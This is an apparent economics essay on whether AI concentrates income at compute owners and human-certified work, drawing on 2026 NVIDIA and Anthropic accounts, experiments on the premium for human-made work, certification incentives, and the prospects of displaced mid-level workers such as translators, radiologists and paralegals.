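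Garicano wants governments and companies to make packaging cheaper by improving access to data and clarifying the rules on verification and liability, because this creates work and keeps wages up. In his model, cheaper packaging also enriches compute owners, so these policies could make the left peak taller. If the packaging cost falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the price of compute rises from 0.5 to 0.7.

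Better AI can have a similar effect. If packaging still costs 0.9 but AI's success rate rises to 0.95, creating tasks becomes worthwhile again and compute earns 0.05. So in this model, better AI can bring less knowledgeable workers out of unemployment, provided packaging doesn't also become more expensive.

The model gives limited support to the third premise because it fixes the amount of compute and values every solved problem at 1, however many there are, so buyers never gain from falling prices. Suppose anybody can supply more compute at a cost of 0.2 per task. Compute initially earns 0.5 per task, so companies add more, and the growing supply of solutions lowers the price of each one. At a price of 0.625, each attempt brings in 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, which just covers 0.3 for packaging and 0.2 for compute. Nobody earns a rent, and buyers pay 0.625 for something that used to cost 1. Compute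 owners can keep collecting a rent only if something stops others from adding capacity.

### Chips and data centres

Chips are the clearest bottleneck so far. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA, the dominant maker of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct production costs, was 74.8%, so it charged about four times those costs. After research and other operating expenses, its operating profit was $77.5 billion, or 67 cents per dollar of sales.

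A year earlier, NVIDIA had made $36.0 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion, or 63 cents per dollar. Its sales have since doubled without any sign that competitors are forcing its margins down. Some of the profit rewards past research and the risk investors took, but a company with close rivals could hardly keep two-thirds of its revenue as profit, so much of that profit is probably rent. Garicano's model predicts such rent when compute is scarce.

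Nvidia expects its gross margin to slip to 71–72% in the following quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Its commitments to buy supplies have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion and would become a burden if customers stopped expanding.

Owners of data centres also profit from the shortage. Anthropic, which has mostly rented its compute, says in its prospectus that capacity under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under multi-year deals (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Anybody with spare machines can earn the difference as a scarcity rent, which should shrink as new data centres open. Owners of sites with spare electrical power are in a similar position.

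Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, estimates that chips and other equipment make up around 80% of the cost of a data centre. A large part of what a data centre's owner collects from AI developers therefore goes to suppliers such as NVIDIA.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic went public in November 2026, so it had to publish detailed accounts. Its third-quarter results show how much revenue, profit and rent can differ.

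| | Second quarter of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Adjusted operating margin | 19% | 15% |

Revenue was about 12 times the $1.4 billion recorded a year earlier. The company blames the operating loss mainly on short-term compute. It also recorded $2 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' charitable donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. The 15% adjusted margin also leaves out the cost of paying staff in shares, which is a real cost to other shareholders.

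Compute suppliers receive far more of Anthropic's revenue than its shareholders do. In the second quarter, compute cost $5.6 billion, or 48 cents of every dollar of sales, while operating profit was 8 cents. Compute costs had fallen quickly relative to sales, however. Tully calculates that in the last quarter of 2025 the company took in less than 70 cents for each dollar it spent on compute. If revenue keeps growing faster than compute costs, developers could still become very profitable.

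The largest loss in Anthropic's accounts has little to do with selling AI. The company had a net loss of $104 billion over the first nine months of 2026, including a $94 billion accounting adjustment, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Most of the adjustment concerned convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. As investors valued the shares more highly, the lenders' right to them also became more valuable, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss. Its operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half of the year.

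The share price is also a poor measure of rent. Anthropic priced its shares at $83, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the end of the day they had fallen to just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The company lost about $260 billion of its value in a few hours without any comparable change in what it sold. Two trillion dollars is about 29 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. That valuation reflects investors' bets on very large future profits and isn't evidence that those profits will arrive.

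Much of the risk in that bet comes from contracts. Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on compute and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months. Seven large infrastructure contracts are worth $630 billion in total, and Tully found that Anthropic can't cancel about 70% of them by value. Its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. If demand fell, Anthropic would still have to pay for unused compute.

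### How long a developer can keep its lead

A developer can charge at most the price of the alternative plus the extra value of its better model, the same kind of limit that applies to the illustrator's fee. The alternative may be an open-weight model, whose trained parameters its developer has published so that anybody with suitable chips can run it. Many companies can sell access to the same open-weight model, and competition between them pushes the price towards the cost of compute. Suppose a law firm can get a document summary worth $7 from an open-weight model for $1. If a proprietary model produces a summary worth $9, its developer can charge at most $3. If that model also costs $1 to run, $2 is left for training and profit. Once the open-weight model improves and its summaries are worth $8.50, the proprietary developer can charge at most $1.50, which leaves 50 cents.

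A developer must therefore keep spending money to develop new models to protect its income. Ide and Talamàs quote Aravind Srinivas, a founder of the AI company Perplexity, who describes spending heavily on a great model only to "watch it be destroyed by the next update". They also cite a survey by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which most businesses were designing their software to make switching between models easy.

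Even a short lead can be valuable, though. In an extension of their model, Ide and Talamàs show that if all AI models need similar amounts of compute, firms use only the best one. Firms would use a weaker model only if it needed much less compute. So a developer could win most of the market with a slightly better model and lose it when a competitor moved ahead.

Anthropic faced some of this pressure in its third quarter. Nolan reports that price cuts and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million compared with the second quarter. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, but customers' extra use would have brought in about $6 billion at the old prices, so customers got back roughly a tenth of that amount. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company struggled relative to OpenAI and others during the quarter, partly because of how its models compared.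 He also notes Anthropic's claim that rivals will beat it unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. Anthropic would have less reason to claim this if its hold on its customers were secure.

Anthropic's sales grew 47% in one quarter, and the number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900. But this growth doesn't amount to a rent if the company has to keep spending to maintain its market position.

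Open-weight models threaten chip makers much less, because someone still has to buy chips to run them. According to secwatch.observer, NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose website is a major source of open-weight models. Whatever NVIDIA's reasons for the deal, chip makers benefit when models are cheap and people run more of them. Competition between developers may therefore move income to chip makers as well as to the public.

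### Application firms, employers and task owners

Harvey sells legal software that uses OpenAI's models. Companies like it do much of the work that Garicano calls packaging, such as turning a lawyer's question into a task and arranging the result so that she can check it. If competitors can do this equally well with the same models, the price of the software will fall until it just covers costs. This is why such firms sit at the low outer edge of the barbell curve. They can earn a rent only if they have something competitors can't copy, such as exclusive data.

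Employers that use AI haven't yet reported a widespread effect on their profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. This gives little support to Edlich and Slok's suggestion that firms are keeping AI's productivity gains by holding down wages. But a company may not notice a small gain or may not attribute it to AI, and the 37% figure doesn't measure how much companies gained.

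Competition among employers can also pass the gains on to customers. If only one magazine cuts its illustrator's fee by $140, it keeps the money. If every magazine does the same, they may compete for readers by lowering subscription prices or printing more pictures. The illustrators would lose as much as before, but the gains would go to readers and would not appear in the profits of the publishers or the AI companies.

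People and firms with loyal customers, exclusive data or a required licence are better placed to keep the gain from AI. In Garicano's second regime, they collect it when compute is plentiful. For example, a publisher whose readers won't switch can pay less for pictures without cutting its prices. A law that reserves a task for professionals gives them some of the same power.

Some technology companies have both compute and customers. Google, for example, runs data centres, develops AI models and has more than 85% of the search market. If compute became so plentiful that it earned nothing, Google could still charge for access to its users. The left peak could then survive with a different source of rent, and the companies at risk would be those that owned only a model or a data centre.

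### Can controlled access hold off competition?

Tholen (2026), in *From human capital to asset ownership*, argues that AI companies make money mainly by controlling access to something scarce, and not by beating competitors on cost or quality. Three mechanisms keep it scarce:

1. Training and running the most advanced models costs so much that few companies can enter the market.
2. Companies rent out access to AI through subscriptions and software connections, and customers who build their work around one system find it expensive to leave.
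3. Companies keep their best models and training data secret or protect them by law.

Tholen accepts that users can choose between competing models, but argues that a few companies control the chips and cloud services those models run on. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic collect rent from users and pay rent to their suppliers. NVIDIA, which Tholen says makes over 80% of high-performance AI chips, fits the argument best. Anthropic fits the second mechanism poorly because its customers can leave, while it remains tied to its suppliers.

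Some Marxist economists object to calling this income rent. Tholen cites Maher and Aquanno, who argue that rent should appear as persistently above-average returns, and that even leading technology firms don't earn these. He replies that his claim concerns how companies obtain income, not whether their profits are unusually high. He also answers the objection that AI developers lose money by attributing the losses to a phase of heavy investment.

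These replies protect the theory by making it harder to test. If neither ordinary profits nor losses count against it, company accounts can't refute it. The third premise requires that owners of AI infrastructure keep a great deal of money, not just that they charge for access. A gym also charges for access, but competition from other gyms can keep its profits low.

Tholen is more persuasive about workers. He points out that competition between interchangeable models makes AI cheaper, which helps employers replace educated workers or bargain with them. The illustrator would be no better off if a price war bankrupted the company that trained the image model but the magazine could still use the model.

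### The labour share

If AI owners were gaining at the expense of workers as a whole, the labour share of national income should fall. Tholen cites an estimate from a 2020 book that this share had fallen to 55%, from almost 70% in the early 1970s. He also cites figures showing that US productivity grew by 86% between 1979 and 2025, while hourly pay rose by 32%. Nearly all of this happened before companies adopted generative AI, so it can't be evidence of AI's effects. At most, it shows that owners had been gaining relative to workers for decades, which might make a further shift more likely.

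Workers can earn more in total even as their share of national income falls. If national income rises from 100 to 120 and workers' income rises from 55 to 60, their share falls from 55% to 50%. Ide and Talamàs prove that this happens in their model, where workers receive all income before AI arrives and compute owners take part of it afterwards. Many individual workers still lose, including those whose knowledge matches AI's.

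Even NVIDIA's profits are modest compared with a whole economy. At the third-quarter rate, its worldwide operating profit would be $310 billion a year, equal to about 1% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy.

Most of those profits also don't yet come from employers' savings on wages. NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products in the quarter, mainly to companies building capacity for future use, while Anthropic took in $17 billion from its customers. Other developers have revenue too, and cloud companies use some of the chips for their own services. But part of the chip maker's rent at the left peak currently comes from investors who expect AI to earn much more later, and who will bear the loss if it doesn't.

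## What buyers pay for human origin, presence and responsibility

Investors are currently paying for part of the barbell's left end. The right end would require customers to pay more for work because a person did it, and the fourth premise also requires the worker to keep the extra money. Experiments with real money give mixed results on whether customers will pay this premium, and there is even less evidence that workers would keep it.

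### Three kinds of human work

McGurk and Khachaturov expect three kinds of work to earn a premium. The first is relational presence, where the customer buys another person's attention, as in therapy, care and tutoring. The second is making objects such as pots and tailored suits, which customers value partly for the maker's effort. The third is accountable work, such as that of a lawyer, physician or licensed engineer, whose clients pay partly for someone who can be sued or lose a licence if the work is bad.

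The three kinds of value are vulnerable to different things. Convincing fakes threaten the potter, while a change in the law could remove the need for a lawyer's signature. One job can also combine several kinds. A therapist, for example, gives attention and is legally responsible for her advice.

Many of these workers will use AI for some tasks, so McGurk and Khachaturov propose a test they call constitutive human presence for work done partly by AI. Work passes if a particular person's judgment, attention or responsibility is part of what the customer is buying. Such work can keep its premium even when AI does the rest.

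| Work | What the customer is buying | AI use that leaves it intact | AI use that removes some or all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The therapist's attention | Writing up notes after the session | Composing the therapist's replies |
| A handmade pot | The potter's own handiwork | Writing the product description | Designing a pot that a machine then shapes |
| A contract with a lawyer's signature | Her judgment and her liability | Writing a draft that she reads and corrects | Writing a draft that she signs unread |

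A lawyer who signs an AI draft without reading it is still liable to her client, but the client doesn't get her judgment. McGurk and Khachaturov list "liability laundering" as the main risk in this kind of work.

A ghostwritten celebrity novel is harder to classify. A "written by a human" label would be accurate, but the person named on the cover didn't write the book. This doesn't matter to readers who only want a good story, but it does to fans who want the celebrity's own imagination. The test depends on why each customer is buying, so one certificate can't work for everybody.

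Experiments have produced conflicting results on how customers value work made jointly by people and AI. McGurk and Khachaturov cite auctions in which even slight AI involvement sharply reduced what people would pay for art. In the experiments behind *Will AI art devalue human creativity?*, people placed joint work between purely human and purely AI work, according to a summary by Columbia Business School. Both results could be right if people place joint work closer to AI work than to human work. In a survey described in Scientific American's *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist*, most people disliked the idea of AI art but were open to it if an artist heavily guided the AI.

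### What people say and what they pay

In *The Handmade Effect* (2015), Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer ran four studies comparing products described as handmade with those described as machine-made. People found the handmade ones more attractive, largely because they felt that such products "contain love". Beliefs about effort, quality, uniqueness, authenticity and pride did not account for the result.

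The appeal of handmade goods depended on the purpose of the purchase. Fuchs and colleagues found that people were keener to buy handmade than machine-made gifts for loved ones, but not for more distant recipients. They also paid more for a handmade gift when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. A law firm ordering document summaries is much more like the buyer who wants performance.

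In *Humans versus AI*, Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023) showed 149 people 30 pictures, each randomly labelled "human-created" or "AI-created". AI had generated all 30, so real differences between human and AI art can't explain the results. The human label raised ratings of liking by 0.17 standard deviations, beauty by 0.22, profundity by 0.47 and monetary worth by 0.61.

The effect on worth is the largest of the four, but participants rated worth on a scale from 1 to 5 and didn't name a price or pay one. They may also have been guessing what other people would pay. Surveys have a similar weakness. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to pay anything when they answered.

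Graelin Mandel and Alex Imas asked people to bid for physical art prints after reading how much AI had contributed to them. *What will be scarce?* (Imas, 2026) reports that human-made prints gained 44% in value when there was one copy instead of many, while AI-generated prints gained 21%. Bidders seem to have felt that AI could always produce another copy.

The experiment provides evidence of a premium, but an illustrator who sells 500 copies of a picture can't also charge for its uniqueness. The result is more encouraging for artists who sell originals than for those who license their work widely.

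Two other experiments with real money found no premium. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the same short story, written by GPT-4. They told half the participants that AI had written it and let the rest believe that a published author had. Halfway through, participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending. The AI label lowered ratings of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations, but both groups offered about 18 cents on average, with a difference of 0.2 cents.

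More than a third of participants said they would pay more for human writing. The AI label lowered their ratings even further, but had almost no effect on what they offered to pay. The experiment could have missed a premium of about two cents, which would be more than a tenth of the price. Participants had already read half the story, so the results may not apply to someone choosing a book in a shop.

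In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) built a small market for computer games with 1,025 participants. Amateurs and creative professionals designed games by instructing an AI coding agent, and an AI also designed games without human help. Other participants said how much they would pay to play each game instead of the basic version it came from.

In the first study, buyers offered 47 cents on average for AI-designed games and 37 cents for human-designed ones. Professionals' games also did worse than AI's, although the professionals had expected theirs to fetch 17 cents more. Across the studies, buyers offered 6.8 cents more for AI games than for human ones when they didn't know who had designed each game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The 0.8-cent difference could easily be due to chance. Telling buyers that their money would go to the human designer made no difference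 either.

The experiment is limited in an important way as a test of human origin. AI wrote the code for every game, so the comparison was between AI working with a person and AI working alone. If slight AI involvement already removes most of the premium, as the art auctions suggest, the experiment had little premium left to detect. But many knowledge workers now use AI much as these designers did, so the result is more relevant to them than a study of handmade pots.

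The experiments' results are consistent with each other if people pay for human origin when they are buying something unique to own or a gift for somebody they love, and pay much less for it when they want a minute's entertainment or the end of a story. Mid-tier knowledge work rarely produces gifts or unique possessions.

### A premium without a Veblen effect

Suppose a potter sells 100 mugs a month at $35, while similar factory mugs cost $20. Her human-provenance premium is $15. If she raises her price to $50 and sales fall to 60, her customers are ordinary buyers who like handmade mugs but will only pay so much for them. If sales rise to 120 because the higher price makes the mugs more impressive to own, she is benefiting from a Veblen effect.

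McGurk and Khachaturov concede that nobody has directly shown a Veblen effect, where a higher price itself increases demand, for human work. Imas and Kristof Madarasz found that people offered roughly twice as much for a product after learning that a randomly chosen group wouldn't be able to have it. That shows a taste for owning what others can't, but a higher price didn't cause the extra demand. To show a Veblen effect, researchers would have to raise the price of verified human work and see sales increase.

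Existing markets don't yet supply this evidence. McGurk and Khachaturov point to Cara, a portfolio site that bans AI-generated submissions, as an early sign of a separate market for human art, but they acknowledge that it doesn't show a lasting price premium.

Their case for certifying human work requires only an ordinary premium. But the distinction affects how many people the right peak could support. With ordinary demand, each additional potter has to sell mugs to buyers who value the mugs a little less, so the premium shrinks as more people try to live on it.

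### When buyers can believe a label

Buyers often can't recognise human work for themselves. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed an online test in which 11,123 people tried to tell 24 human-made pictures from 26 AI-generated ones. The median score was 60%, against 50% for guessing. People were also 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite, after the researchers allowed for differences between people and between pictures.

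Whatever respondents thought of AI art, between a third and two-fifths of them made this mistake, choosing as their favourite an AI-generated picture that they believed a human had made. They were all readers of one blog, so the exact figures may not apply to art buyers in general. But a buyer who wants to pay extra for human work could easily pay it for an AI picture unless sellers have to prove where their work came from.

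McGurk and Khachaturov describe when such proof works, using the economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling:

cost of falsely claiming human origin > premium > cost of proving human origin

If the first part fails, sellers of AI work can profit by lying, and if the second fails, honest workers have no reason to obtain proof.

Suppose unlabelled art prints sell for $20 and verified human ones for $35, a premium of $15. An illustrator pays a certifier $2,000 a year and sells 500 prints, so certification costs her $4 a print. A dishonest seller of AI prints has a 10% chance of being caught on each print and paying a $300 penalty, so the expected penalty is $30 a print. The condition holds because the $15 premium is more than the illustrator's certification cost and less than the dishonest seller's expected penalty.

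Now suppose AI gets better at imitating the marks of human work, and inspectors catch only 3% of false labels. Lying now costs an average of $9 a print and brings in $15, so AI sellers start using the label. Buyers notice that the label no longer means much and stop paying extra. The illustrator still pays $4 a print for her certificate but no longer earns the premium that covered it. To deter lying at the new detection rate, the penalty would have to exceed $500.

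The system can also fail because human work has become more desirable. McGurk and Khachaturov expect the premium for it to grow as AI output spreads. If the premium reaches $35, lying becomes profitable even at the original detection rate, because its expected cost is only $30. Enforcement would then have to become stricter while imitation was also getting easier.

They also argue that the claim itself partly guarantees the condition, because an AI-made product can't truthfully be labelled human-made. This is unconvincing, because a false label earns the premium for as long as buyers believe it.

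High certification costs exclude small producers. An illustrator who sells 100 prints a year would pay $20 a print for the same certificate, more than the premium it brings. Well-known artists may not need one, because their clients know them personally. An art director who has worked with the same illustrator for ten years can ask her how she made a picture. McGurk and Khachaturov expect such informal trust to come first and formal certification to follow as fakes multiply.

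### What content credentials can prove

Content Credentials are records attached to a file under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. They can show where a picture came from, how people edited it and whether AI tools contributed. Cryptographic signatures make later tampering with the record detectable.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a person supplied the creative work. An illustrator could generate a picture with AI on one computer and copy it by hand on another, and her drawing program would accurately record six hours of brushstrokes. A log showing that a lawyer had an AI draft open for 40 minutes can't prove that she thought about it. A missing credential also proves little, because an honest artist may never have used the system.

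McGurk and Khachaturov therefore want records of the working process that identify who wrote something, who reviewed it and who is responsible for it. They don't want to rely on software that tries to detect AI output, because its accuracy is disputed. They also oppose continuous monitoring of workers and want certifiers to collect only the information needed to support a particular claim.

Preventing cheating and protecting privacy conflict to some extent. Filming an illustrator all day would make cheating harder, while accepting her signed statement would protect her privacy but make lying easy. A professional body could reduce the conflict by making random checks and expelling members who lie, since losing a career is a heavier penalty than losing one sale.

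### AI companions and human attention

McGurk and Khachaturov argue that if people mainly wanted another human's attention, AI companions should appeal mostly to those who can't get it. They distinguish companions from professional therapy or care, where they think human attention is essential.

Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and around 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship. Only about 7% lacked such a friendship, so at least 26% of those surveyed, or nearly four-fifths of companion users, had both kinds of companionship.

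A lack of friends can't explain most of this use. Young people who used AI as a friend did report more loneliness, so some may have had friends but seen too little of them. *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*, a separate Elon University survey of 1,000 American users of AI companions, found that some preferred dealing with AI to dealing with people.

Neither survey shows people replacing a therapist with AI. But Gault reports that 68% of the young people had asked AI for advice, which is closer to what a tutor or counsellor provides.

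A client can prefer a human therapist and still leave her for a cheaper AI. Suppose he values an hour with her at $200 and an hour with an AI at $120, and the AI costs $1. The AI leaves him $119 better off, so the most she can charge and keep him is $81. If she has been charging $150, he will switch to the AI even though he values an hour with her $80 more.

Some businesses have found that customers want people around. Imas describes how Starbucks tried to automate more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. The company also brought back ceramic cups and comfortable seats, so it's hard to know how much of the benefit came from the staff. The example also doesn't show whether Starbucks paid its baristas more, only that it hired more of them.

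### Signatures, licences and liability

Work that involves accountability is better protected than the other two kinds, because the law often requires a qualified person to take responsibility. McGurk and Khachaturov describe this as a floor maintained by law rather than economics, so lawmakers and regulators can lower it.

Utah has approved a Nolla Health service, priced from $4.99 a month, in which AI writes initial acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah's other new pilots cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*).

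A physician is still responsible, but can spend far less time on each patient. If each check takes five minutes, a physician who reviews every prescription can cover 12 an hour, while one who samples one in twenty can cover 240. The pilot shows that keeping a human responsible doesn't necessarily preserve many jobs, though it is weak evidence about riskier medicine because Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

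A lawyer's signature raises the same problem. In the earlier contract example, an AI draft had a 3% chance of a $50,000 mistake, an expected loss of $1,500. Suppose a lawyer can reduce the chance to 1% by checking the draft for an hour, which costs $200 of her time. If she also agrees to pay for any remaining mistake, her expected cost rises by $500 to $700. The client would pay up to $1,500 to remove the risk, and the $800 difference could be a scarcity rent.

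She can collect it only if few other people can offer the same service. A licence restricts who may sign, but AI lets each licensed lawyer handle more contracts. If drafting used to take ten hours and checking takes one, the existing lawyers could sign ten times as many contracts. Unless clients order far more of them, competition would push the fee towards $700, most of which would be compensation for risk.

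Companies can take on liability too. MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) summarizes work by the economist Christian Catalini, who expects software firms to sell guaranteed outcomes and bear the risk. A large firm can spread that risk over thousands of contracts and pay for occasional mistakes from its profits. Some of the money clients pay for accountability would then go to the firm's owners, possibly including AI companies at the other end of the barbell.

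### Checking as a scarce skill

Catalini argues more broadly that AI makes work cheap to produce, while the time people need to check it stays roughly the same. Value should therefore move to people who can decide what to ask for and confirm that the result is right. He recommends that people set the goal, machines do the work, and experts certify the results.

Some experts could plausibly earn more this way, especially where mistakes are costly and hard to spot, but the higher pay may not last. If AI's error rate in the contract example falls from 3% to 0.6%, the client's expected loss on an unchecked draft falls to $300. A lawyer who still catches two-thirds of mistakes would bear $100 of remaining risk and $200 of work. Those costs add up to the client's $300 expected loss, leaving her no rent. She would keep her rent only if the law required her signature or the contracts became riskier.

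The time needed to check work can fall in some fields. Computers can verify a formal mathematical proof, but the Center for AI Safety found that automated judges of freelance work are still unreliable.

Buyers may also decide not to check the AI's work. Catalini warns that firms have an incentive to use AI that scores well on visible measures such as speed and volume, while other people are harmed by hidden errors. Expert checking could then be scarce and valuable to society but not well paid. Liability rules would change that, because firms that have to pay for their errors have a reason to hire people to find them.

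Catalini also warns that companies automating entry-level work may run short of experienced people to supervise AI, although he thinks AI could help beginners learn faster.

### Who keeps the premium

In the art print example, buyers would pay $35 for a verified human picture. If thousands of illustrators will supply one for $22, including the cost of proof, competition will bring the price close to $22. Buyers still value human work $15 more, but they keep most of that value themselves. A worker can collect a lasting rent only if buyers want her work in particular or few people can supply anything similar.

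This is a serious problem for relational work, because many people can provide patient attention. Humans already do care work, and it is mostly poorly paid even though it is often essential. If robots make families value human carers more, an agency could charge them more without raising wages, as long as it can easily recruit staff. McGurk and Khachaturov add that migrants, informal workers and people on low incomes may be least able to afford certification.

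Platforms could take the premium that buyers pay for scarcer human work. An illustrator who earns an extra $15 a print and spends $4 proving that she made it is $11 better off. If one platform controls both certification and access to buyers, it can charge her nearly all of that $11 and she will still gain slightly by keeping the label. It could also rank workers by how human they appear and push them to do whatever raises their score.

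McGurk and Khachaturov want certificates that workers can take from one platform to another, audits of any scoring system, and a role for workers in governing the systems that certify them. A portable certificate would help the illustrator only if she had somewhere else to sell, since a single dominant marketplace could still charge her for access to its customers.

Collective bargaining can protect workers even when customers don't care whether a person did the work. For example, the Writers Guild of America West won contract terms that require disclosure of AI material and limit companies' power to make writers use AI.

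## Where people displaced from mid-level work could go

Screenwriters have a union that can bargain over AI, but most translators, illustrators and paralegals don't. The barbell account's fifth premise is that if such workers lose their jobs, or the scarcity rent that made the jobs worth having, nothing else will restore a comparable number of well-paid mid-level jobs. That could prove false if lower prices bring in enough extra work for people to keep their jobs, if AI equips them to make decisions that only elite professionals make now, or if richer customers spend more on services they want a person to provide. Otherwise, many displaced workers will have to take lower-paid jobs that machines can't yet do.

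### When lower prices bring more work

If AI reduces the time each translation takes, translators may end up working fewer hours in total or more. The result depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. If AI halves both the hours per translation and the price, and the elasticity is e, then

new total hours ÷ old total hours = 2ᵉ ÷ 2

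At an elasticity of 0.5, clients buy 41% more translations, and total hours fall to about 71% of their old level. At 1.5, clients buy nearly three times as many, and hours rise to about 141%.

This assumes that the price falls as far as the hours do. If agencies or AI suppliers keep half the saving, the price falls by only a quarter. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, clients then buy 54% more translations, and translators' hours fall to 77% of the old total. How the saving is split therefore affects how much work is left as well as who profits.

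Extra demand also helps workers only if people do some of the extra work. IKEA introduced a customer-service chatbot in 2021, and within two years it was resolving about 47% of inquiries (Wong 2026, *The Skill Content of AI*). Customers would have had to send 89% more inquiries for IKEA's human agents to handle as many as before. The essay *Where will call center workers go* argues that the number of calls to answer is roughly fixed, and that a human charges $2 to $10 for a call that AI will handle for pennies. Even if cheaper service led people to call more often, AI would probably answer most of the extra calls because it costs so much less.

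Economists can't yet say which occupations have elastic enough demand. In a debate hosted by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, Alex Imas said that economists have no data on consumers' demand elasticities. Patel added that a company can dismiss software engineers this year, but the economy may need much longer to find uses for far more software.

### Why radiologists are still in demand

In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists' average salary was $571,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes a shortage of radiologists that has persisted even though US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products. Some hospitals and imaging centres have backlogs of more than a month.

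Radiology is weak evidence that making work cheaper creates more demand for it. Chicago Booth Review attributes the shortage of radiologists partly to an ageing population, which would need more scans even if AI had not made them cheaper to read. Radiology is more useful for explaining why a job can survive when machines do some of its tasks.

Part of the explanation is that each model looks for only one finding or disease, and together the models cover a small fraction of real imaging work, according to Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. About 60% of them target stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration in which a system found a fracture in one forearm bone but missed another an inch away, because its developers hadn't trained it on the second bone. A hospital can pay tens of thousands of dollars a year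 for each product and still need someone to look at the whole image.

Jobs also bundle tasks. Radiologists compare scans with patients' histories, judge how urgent each case is, explain the results and sign the report. In their 2026 book *Messy Jobs*, Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu distinguish between strong and weak bundles. An employer can easily split a weak bundle among different people or machines. Splitting a strong bundle costs too much, so AI helps the worker without replacing her.

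Suppose a radiologist spends 15 minutes on a case, nine examining the scan and six on everything else. AI now examines the scan. If somebody who hasn't looked at it can do the rest, the hospital can give that work to a lower-paid employee, and the radiologist's job disappears. But if whoever does the rest has to spend five minutes understanding the scan first, each case still takes a radiologist 11 minutes. The occupation survives, but the hospital will need as many radiologists as before only if the number of scans rises by 36%.

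Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, thinks the idea of jobs as bundles of tasks may be incomplete. He knows of no identified task at which radiologists beat AI, yet the number of radiologists is growing. He suspects that most people couldn't break their own job into tasks that add up to the whole. This is compatible with the products being narrow, because AI can beat radiologists in every comparison researchers have set up and still be unable to do work that nobody has defined clearly enough to test. But it gives little assurance about later systems, which may not need anyone to divide the job into tasks.

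Radiology offers little reassurance to mid-tier workers. The essay *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs* argues that several features of the field make it a poor guide to others. Licensing and liability, which Garicano emphasizes, are plausibly among them. A hospital needs a qualified person to answer for a diagnosis, but a law firm can use an AI summary without a paralegal's signature. Magazine illustration is also a weak bundle once an art director can do everything except the drawing. Radiologists were already elite professionals, so their high pay does not add mid-level jobs.

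### Giving mid-level workers elite decisions

AI could also create better mid-level jobs. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs*, Autor (2024) points out that computers made information easy to get but left elite experts in charge of the decisions that depend on it. He proposes using AI to help more people make some of the decisions that doctors, lawyers, software engineers and professors make now. These people would need relevant knowledge, but less training than those experts. He presents this as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible".

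Suppose a client wants a simple will. A paralegal with AI makes more mistakes than a lawyer but far fewer than AI working alone, and charges much less than the lawyer.

| Who writes the will | Price | Expected cost of mistakes | Total cost to the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | $800 | $50 | $850 |
| Paralegal with AI | $250 | $100 | $350 |
| AI alone | $10 | $500 | $510 |
| A later AI alone | $10 | $150 | $160 |

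The paralegal has a good business with the first AI, but she wouldn't have one without AI because her mistakes would be too costly. The later AI also reduces the expected cost of her mistakes, to $60, but she can now charge no more than $100 without losing the client. Autor's proposal works only while AI is good enough to guide a less qualified person but not good enough to replace them.

Most US states don't let paralegals give legal advice on their own, so this paralegal couldn't open for business until the rules changed. If regulators let her work with AI but barred AI from working alone, she could keep charging more than $100 after the later model arrived.

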